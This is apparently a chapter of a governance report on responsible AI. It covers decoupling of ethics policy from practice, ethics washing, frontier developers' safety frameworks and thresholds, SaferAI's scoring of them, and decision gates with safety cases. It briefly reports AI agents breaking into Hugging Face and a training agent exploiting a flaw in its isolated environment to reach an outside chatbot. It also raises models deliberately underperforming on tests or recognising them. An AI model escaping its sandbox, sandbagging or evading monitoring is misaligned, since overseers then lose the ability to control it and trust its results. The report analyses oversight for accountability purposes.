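Schiff and colleagues offer five explanations. AI affects people in more ways than its designers foresee. So many people share responsibility that nobody clearly holds it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Engineers and social scientists define problems differently, so an engineer may reduce fairness to one formula while an ethicist may offer nothing specific enough to build. There are too many tools (an earlier review listed 106) and little evidence about which ones work. Finally, companies often separate the people who build a system from those who are supposed to think about its consequences.

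Their remedy is a broad impact assessment that mixed teams carry out repeatedly. As a model, they recommend IEEE 7010, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE that covers twelve areas of human well-being. They acknowledge that they helped develop the standard, and they argue from existing literature without testing the remedy.

Three of the five causes (unforeseen effects, professional differences and the surplus of tools) are mainly about understanding. Interviews with practitioners suggest that better training and tools won't largely fix the problem, as they should if these three were the main causes.

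Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Companies mostly judged people on revenue and on measures such as clicks and new users. Companies tended to act on ethical problems only under outside pressure, so staff learned to ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about …?" Whether anyone listened to a concern could depend on the seniority of the person who raised it. At a later workshop, several groups concluded that people at many levels of a company need the power to veto an AI system, and that nobody should be able to overrule the veto.

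For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers generally described product teams as agreeable and happy to help, but struggled to get their recommendations adopted because they had no authority and little backing from leadership. Anything that might delay a launch risked being dropped, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on, so after months of winning over a team, they might have to start again with its replacement.

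Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to sell their ideas inside the company. One technique is to present an ethical problem as a fault in the product. That could work for the hiring software, since employers want to find the qualified women it misses. It would work much less well for a feature that customers like but that harms somebody else. The workers also took a personal risk by objecting, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most from this.

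Ethics staff usually try to persuade the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and gets it ready to launch. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they saw their role in the use of generative AI. In 25 interviews, the managers tended to describe themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics, and one said he was trusting that his colleagues had approved the tool. So an ethics specialist who wins over a product manager may have persuaded the wrong person. Managers have a motive to play down their power, but their account fits the complaints from ethics staff quite well.

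Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, about half of whom called themselves product managers. Some 77% said the unclear meaning of "responsibility" was a challenge. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, most commonly protecting data privacy (47%). Only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The study reports that some practices were "up to fourteen times more likely" under the right conditions. That figure compares adversarial testing at companies with and without a policy on generative AI, and it is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, for example, the ratio would imply about 43% at companies with one, or roughly nine times as many. The survey also can't show that the policy caused the testing, because companies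 that already test their systems may be more likely to write a policy. All the answers are self-reported, and Google funded the research.

Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices in the survey, including audits and bias tests. The exceptions were protecting privacy and documenting data or models, which managers can often do without requesting funding.

This evidence suggests that ethical principles are lost more because of weak authority and incentives than because of poor understanding. Toolkits and awareness both spread after 2022, according to Deng and colleagues, yet practitioners kept reporting that other work came first. The two kinds of cause are also connected, since a company that gives ethics work low priority is unlikely to pay for much training in it. An impact assessment may well help, but it mainly produces documentation if the person responsible for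 it can't delay a launch.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call this pattern decoupling, a term John Meyer and Brian Rowan used in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them to. A school with a curriculum policy, or a company with an ethics committee, looks properly run and wins support more easily. But following the formal rules strictly might disrupt the actual work, so the organisation keeps the structure, leaves the work largely alone, and avoids inspecting it too closely. Decoupling can persist without a conspiracy, because everyone may assume in good faith that everyone else is doing their job.

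Ali and colleagues illustrate the idea with a head teacher who introduces a plan to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Drawing on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, they also distinguish two forms. In the first, staff don't carry out the policy, as would happen if the hiring company never ran its fairness test. In the second, staff carry out the policy, but it has little connection with its intended result. The company would show this form if it ran the test before every launch on data that looked nothing like its customers' applicants.

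Bromley and Powell expect the second form to become more common as outsiders demand transparency, especially where results are hard to measure. It is much easier to check whether a company follows its own policy than whether the policy does any good. Once people start checking, ignoring the policy looks like a moral failure, so the company follows it.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, showed how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and procedures. Courts then treated these as evidence of good conduct even where the underlying practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later found something similar in corporate privacy work. Deng and colleagues cite both and suspect that responsible AI may be following the same pattern.

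The reported growth in ethics jobs, committees and documents could therefore mean that companies are building fairer products, or that they have moved from the first form of decoupling to the second. People interviewed about procedures would give much the same answers in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure outcomes, such as the share of qualified women who reach the shortlist before and after a company introduces its test.

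### When the gap is ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they invent or exaggerate a concern for ethics to protect their reputation. Some evidence supports the charge. Deng and colleagues cite studies of organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and practitioners in several studies worried that their own work had become a performance.

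Schiff and colleagues accept that this may be true of some firms but prefer a more charitable explanation. A company contains competing groups with different aims, so the person who sets the launch dates may never have read the ethical principles, even though the person who wrote them may have been sincere.

Smith and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from genuine action by whether principles and policies turn into regular practice. Regular practice is a sensible thing to look for, but requiring it is too harsh a test, because every company would fail in the first month of a new policy. What managers know and continue to claim matters more. A company that announces bias testing in January and has tested two of its nine products by June is behind schedule. If its managers know this and leave "we test every product for bias" on its website, the company is misleading people, even if it was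 sincere in January.

Immaturity is a good excuse for some companies. A start-up with eight employees may have nobody who understands fairness measures, and even a large company may struggle with generative AI, where practitioners find it hard to say what a fair output would be. The excuse is weaker for a large company with an older kind of product. Deng and colleagues date the start of most technology companies' work on responsible AI to 2018. A company that has spent years measuring which version of a web page sells more can't easily claim that it is unable to compare shortlists.

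How a company responds when its staff report a problem is better evidence of its intentions than the problem itself. An immature company that means well will tend to make some effort to fix it, such as assigning an engineer or accepting a few weeks' delay. A company acting in bad faith is more likely to improve its description of the product without fixing it. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought their employers had moved beyond ethics washing. They pointed to internal investigations of possible problems, rewards for taking risks in the public interest, and arrangements that let departments work together.

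Outsiders rarely see any of this. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Public documents like those Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO analysed can show that a company has described no controls, but not why. To answer the charge, a company could publish a list of the launches its reviewers delayed, changed or stopped, with the reasons. An empty list would not prove bad faith, since teams may fix problems before the review, but the company would then need to show those fixes.

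## What a company's safety framework commits it to

Engineers can't act on principles like "treat people fairly" or "keep dangerous models under control" until somebody defines what they require. In their safety frameworks, frontier developers try to define what counts as dangerous and what must happen then, for the most severe risks. At their best, these frameworks state in advance which test result will lead to which precaution.

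### How a framework works, part by part

A complete framework has six parts. The company identifies the risks, states how much risk it will accept, chooses a measurable indicator of the risk, sets a threshold for that indicator, ties the threshold to a safeguard of a stated strength, and says what it will do if the safeguard isn't ready. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, adapted most of the terms below from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

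Most companies' frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. For each risk, the company should work out how a model could lead to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model carries out every step of a break-in to a well-protected corporate network without human help. The company also needs some way to find risks not on its list.

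The company then sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally this combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state how likely such harm may be before the company has to act.

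Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so the company needs a key risk indicator, something measurable that tends to rise with the risk. The indicator is usually a model's performance on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it could also be something outside the company, such as the skill of known attackers. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the company must respond.

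A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Pairing it with an indicator of the model's capability produces an "if-then" commitment, which requires the safeguard to reach a set strength if the model reaches a set capability. The last part says what the company will do if the safeguard falls short, which could mean delaying a release, stopping training or withdrawing a model already on sale.

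The parts depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if the model helped freely. That gives an expected 0.1 successful attempts a year. If the company will tolerate only 0.001, its filter has to stop 99% of these people. A filter that stops 95% would leave an expected 0.005, five times what the company will tolerate.

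The 99% figure is ambiguous because it could refer to attempts or to people. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts may stop a much smaller share of persistent people, since someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The calculation also assumes that people who can defeat the filter are no better than the others at making weapons, which is doubtful.

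Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, and none that showed in advance that its pairs of thresholds would keep risk within its tolerance.

### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

Two companies announced in the autumn of 2026 that they had crossed important thresholds in their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model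 to be designated Critical, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

The test result did lead to a response, but the framework had left much of that response open. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its security measures in some detail for the level below Critical, but not for Critical itself. Outsiders therefore had little basis for predicting what Astra would need. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also changing the framework at the time, and puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

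Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the speedup seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

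"Double" the rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. At double the rate, they would gain 81× in a year (9 × 9), not 18×. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because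 the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had extensive non-public data, and if reviewers with that much access can only call a crossing plausible, the threshold is hard to use as a trigger.

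If Anthropic crosses this threshold, it plans measures including ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, but it isn't obliged to stop. Separately, it recommends that all developers at this level make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that their own employees, including the chief executive, couldn't cause one by misusing it. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

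### Five frameworks compared

A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists version 3.4 as current. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework when it classified Astra. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Those companies may have revised them since.

| Framework | Main risks covered | Form of the thresholds | If safeguards fall short |
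|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Descriptions of capability, with some numbers for AI research | Delay in two stated scenarios; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical, with a few numbers | "Halt further development" at Critical |
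| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research; misalignment as an exploratory category | Mostly one critical level per risk, in words | No clear, binding promise to halt |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a described scenario | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A scale of harm: over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "May" temporarily shut down the system |

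The same model could cross a threshold at one company and none at another. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, the ability that put Astra at OpenAI's highest level. Anthropic says its policy covers only some of the risks it considers important, so it may still address hacking in other ways. But a reader can't predict from the framework what Anthropic would do about a model like Astra.

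Numerical thresholds can be just as hard to apply as verbal ones, even though they look stricter. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is met when a generational advance, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. This is unusually specific, but someone still has to decide what counts as a generational advance.

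Internal deployment is a newer concern. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover a model that only its staff use if the company decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that decision, though staff may have been using the model for some time before then. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

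OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the precautions for internal deployment. Under Meta's framework, only a small number of experts would have access to a model at the critical level. California now requires large developers to cover internal deployment in their published frameworks, so more detail should follow.

The largest differences concern what happens when safeguards fall short. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It makes a similar promise if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In that situation, Anthropic says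 only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI's promise to halt is firmer, but it doesn't cover withdrawing a model already on sale. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's policy they assessed allowed the company to consider competitors' practices when judging its own safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework. Meta's word "uniquely" has much the same effect, since a model can't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already enables it. Such clauses make some sense for a single company, because holding back a model adds little safety if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

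### What SaferAI's study measured

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. The team scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may". One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

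| Part of the framework | Median score | Best company | Copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest overall, followed by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

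The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. The overall score would be 54%, three times the median, so companies could apparently improve a great deal by adopting provisions that already exist. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators offer established models for arrangements such as risk officers and internal audit.

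The 54% probably somewhat overestimates what is practical. It takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it includes scores where the researchers were a little generous. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

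Nearly all the frameworks share three weaknesses, one of which is the lack of a good process for finding new kinds of risk. Nine companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream dedicated to finding such risks. Meta describes workshops that could add new risks to its list, but in little detail.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, mostly because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without providing a way to check whether they apply. Without a stated tolerance, even a company's own staff will struggle to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough.

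The remaining weakness is in safeguards against loss of control, which Stelling and colleagues found to be the weakest area within safeguards and monitoring, with a median score of 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to develop an argument for safety but didn't explain how. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued through eight claims that the risk from misaligned models is low or likely to be contained, and listed ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. This is an improvement on the earlier promise, though Anthropic is still judging its own models.

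The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies write, not what they do. It would give a low score to a company with excellent habits but a short document, and a high score to one that breaks detailed promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The criteria also reward having a process regardless of its quality, so a company could gain marks for a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

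The scores also involve judgement, and the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also has some stake in the results. It helped write G42's framework, and the criteria come from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with SaferAI.

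Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company called a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise to pause that GovAI describes, and it has revised the policy four times since. OpenAI's rewrite may soon outdate its score too. Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the study, loosening firm wording in several places, and their scores reflect the later versions.

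### A clause that nobody can break

A common type of clause reads like this invented example: "If a model shows serious cyberattack capabilities, we may consider delaying its release, as appropriate." If a model does show them, the company follows the clause whether it delays the release or briefly discusses a delay and launches anyway. Even if nobody raises the subject, the company hasn't broken its word, because "may" permits it to consider a delay but doesn't require it to.

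Changing "may" to "will" would only make the ten-minute discussion compulsory. The company would also still decide what counts as "serious" and "appropriate", and could do so after seeing the results. A version that the company could break might read:

> If a model completes 5 or more of the 20 exercises in our published cyberattack test without human help, we will not give customers access until an outside team has spent at least 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and has failed to obtain a working attack. If we release it without meeting this condition, we will announce that within seven days and explain why.

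If the model completes seven exercises and customers get access after 50 hours of outside testing, the company has broken its promise, and anyone with the records can show it. The clause still lets engineers test an early version of the model or make little effort to draw out what it can do, so the company should also specify which version they must test and how much effort they must make. The threshold of five exercises is also somewhat arbitrary, and a model that completes four does not trigger the requirement.

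A specific deadline makes a lapse easier to identify than a promise to test "regularly" does. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. That admission remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains another checkable example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses, combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a critic might dispute it, but the goal is specific enough to judge the result against. The company describes its roadmap goals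 as public goals, not hard commitments.

### The case for discretion

The three-day delay also supports the opposite argument, that a strict deadline can make testing worse. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and that the three-month limit had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. It extended the limit to six months. A company that rushed a test to meet the old deadline would have had a better compliance record but known less about its model.

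The first policy also called for a safety margin that would let a model grow sixfold in scale before it became dangerous. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with any confidence. The company also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, so it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about a future model's safety.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been just as troublesome. The company reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July change, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. There are reasonable arguments for that choice, but Anthropic both decided what counts as crossing the threshold and has to respond if it is crossed.

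Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can suit a framework meant to help a company learn. It works much less well if regulators and the public need to use the framework to hold the company to account. The researchers also suggest that letting outside auditors verify what the company does could partly substitute for firm wording.

Unsettled science justifies giving a company discretion over methods, such as which test to run or which filter to use, but it is a much weaker reason for discretion over whether to respond at all or whether to tell anyone. A company that doesn't know which test is best can still say which one it will use before it sees the score. Anthropic's current policy contains several firm procedural commitments. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, discuss in it whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and record every change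 to the policy. Outsiders can check when a report was published, but they can't check whether executives "strongly considered" a pause.

Companies could also put expiry dates on precise clauses. A developer might commit to a particular test and threshold until 30 June, then publicly renew or replace them. That would let it correct a bad threshold on a scheduled date rather than in the week of a launch.

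## Who decides whether a model goes ahead

A company can set its tests and thresholds months ahead, but someone has to read the results and decide what happens to the model. Frontier developers make these decisions at decision gates, points where a model may not move to its next stage until named people have reviewed evidence and approved. The protection a gate gives depends on what the reviewers see, whether they can refuse approval, and who can overrule them.

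### OpenAI's gates

In November 2026, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published an account of how it handles a model between training and release. A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Evidence for entering the stage |
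|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with training cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation before training continues (an aim, not yet a settled rule) |
| Internal deployment | Staff's daily work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
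| External deployment | Customers' work | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users | More tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, and alerts from internal use |

The check during training is the newest idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A check at this stage covers models that never reach customers, including the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A review held only before release would have missed that model.

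Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays records of past jobs from Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI treats the start of internal use as a major change in risk because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The reviewers also face pressure from their own colleagues, who are waiting for the model to speed up their work.

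For a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the monitoring alerts raised during staff use. Those alerts may be the best evidence for the release decision, because they come from real work, where a model is less likely to act as if it is being tested. A company that shortens the period of internal use to meet a launch date will have fewer alerts to review.

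### Who can overrule the reviewers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group can't refuse anything by itself, because OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to an appendix, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has drawn attention to leadership's power to override the group.

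There is a reasonable case for giving the chief executive the final say. A group that could veto launches but lost nothing from delays might refuse too often, and a single decision-maker can't blame a committee afterwards. But the chief executive also has to raise money and beat competitors, and so is under the most commercial pressure.

The board's power to reverse a decision helps only if the board hears about the decision in time. Suppose the advisory group asks on Monday for two more weeks of testing, the chief executive says no on Tuesday, and the model launches on Thursday. If the board committee learns of the disagreement at its next monthly meeting, reversing the decision would mean withdrawing a product that millions of people already use, which is far harder than delaying the launch. A company could fix this with little effort by sending the committee every rejected recommendation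 and waiting, say, three days before acting on the rejection.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second document covering the same decisions, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Later reviewers can then check whether the reasoning still holds. For example, if the justification assumes that only staff will have access, the company should reconsider its decision if it plans to admit 50 outside customers.

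The same document says a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but doesn't say by whom. The approver is named in an appendix of the older framework. The procedures also apply to internally used models only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach when it published the document in May 2026. By August it considered the original version, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The rules on who decides may therefore change too. The November account states that the advisory group "may" examine the decision at each stage, but doesn't promise that it will.

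Someone also has to be able to stop a model between gates. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in its isolated environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now has a central control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. This is a real improvement, but if most of the September delay came from people working out what had happened and whether they were allowed to act, a faster switch would not have shortened it much.

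### What a safety case has to contain

Ideally, the documentation OpenAI wants at its gates would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted them later. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain how those industries use the method and criticise AI developers for using the term while following little of the method.

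A safety case first describes the system and its setting, because an argument that holds when 200 staff use the system may not hold when the public does. It then states an overall claim, such as "using this model for internal coding will not cause serious harm outside the company". Next, it lists the events that could cause harm. For each one, it explains which controls reduce the likelihood or severity and cites evidence that those controls work. Finally, it describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the controls, and a named person decides whether to accept it.

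One hazardous event for the coding model is an agent reaching the internet without permission. The control might be two separate barriers. The argument would be that a single flaw can't defeat both, and the evidence might be three weeks of attempts by skilled attackers. The residual risk would include flaws the attackers didn't find. If both barriers depend on the same piece of software, the argument fails even though all the evidence is accurate. A reviewer can find that kind of mistake only if someone has written the argument down.

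A common fault is to present evidence without arguing why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence. If a model fails all 20 hacking exercises in a test, someone still has to explain why that means it couldn't attack a real company, and why they believe it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

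According to Stelling and colleagues, AI developers mostly use three kinds of argument that a model is safe: it lacks the dangerous ability, its safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt harm. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, so it has to rely on the other two.

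Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests before delivery only confirm this. In many AI safety cases, the developer essentially reports that it looked for problems in a finished model and found none. Feakins and colleagues also reject a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, because a careful organisation is even more important when a model is powerful and nobody fully understands it. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation during training partly addresses the objection about timing.

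Safety cases can also fail completely. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the hazards they identified unresolved. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence, has a related worry that writing a safety case harms people's thinking. That could easily happen when the writers' employer wants to launch the model.

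One proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. An AI developer could still try using both, since a trial would need only two engineers, a fortnight and the same test data.

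OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so its reviewers probably don't receive them yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance with future rules.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before releasing a model, they had to send their decision and the underlying reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company plans, lists this escalation as a distinctive part of Anthropic's approach.

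Requiring a second person to approve a model is useful if that person is free to refuse. In 2024 Anthropic gave this role, called Responsible Scaling Officer, to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan would have understood the evidence as well as anyone, but he was also helping to lead the research he had to judge, and a bank would normally give those jobs to different people.

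At Google DeepMind, committees approve the plan for responding when a model reaches an alert threshold, while OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. However, it isn't clear that refusing the plan would stop the launch. An outsider also can't tell which committee would decide in a given case, because the policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* refers to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

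### Four layers of control

Older industries rely on more than one check. Banks and many other large companies use a version of what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model, with the board above the three lines. Applied to an AI developer, it would look roughly like this.

| Layer | Job | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that build and launch the model | Run tests, operate safeguards and answer for the risk | Time in the schedule, and permission to stop their own work |
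| Separate risk function | Set the rules and challenge the teams' conclusions | Raw test results, a manager outside the product teams, and authority to delay a launch |
| Internal audit | Check whether the other two do what they claim | Access to any record, and a direct line to the board |
| Board | Decide how much risk is acceptable, and appoint or dismiss the chief executive | Information that management hasn't filtered, and enough expertise to question it |

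Information matters most, because the other powers are of little use without it. If, for illustration, the first three layers each miss 20% of serious problems and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of problems get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the risk function and the auditors both rely on a summary written by the launch team, they'll miss whatever it leaves out, and the rate could rise back to nearly 20%. Adding another committee that reads the same summary would barely help.

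A reviewer's independence depends mostly on who sets their pay and who can reassign them. An honest risk officer who reports to the head of product may still learn to raise only the objections that seem worth the trouble. Internal auditors have more independence because they report to the board.

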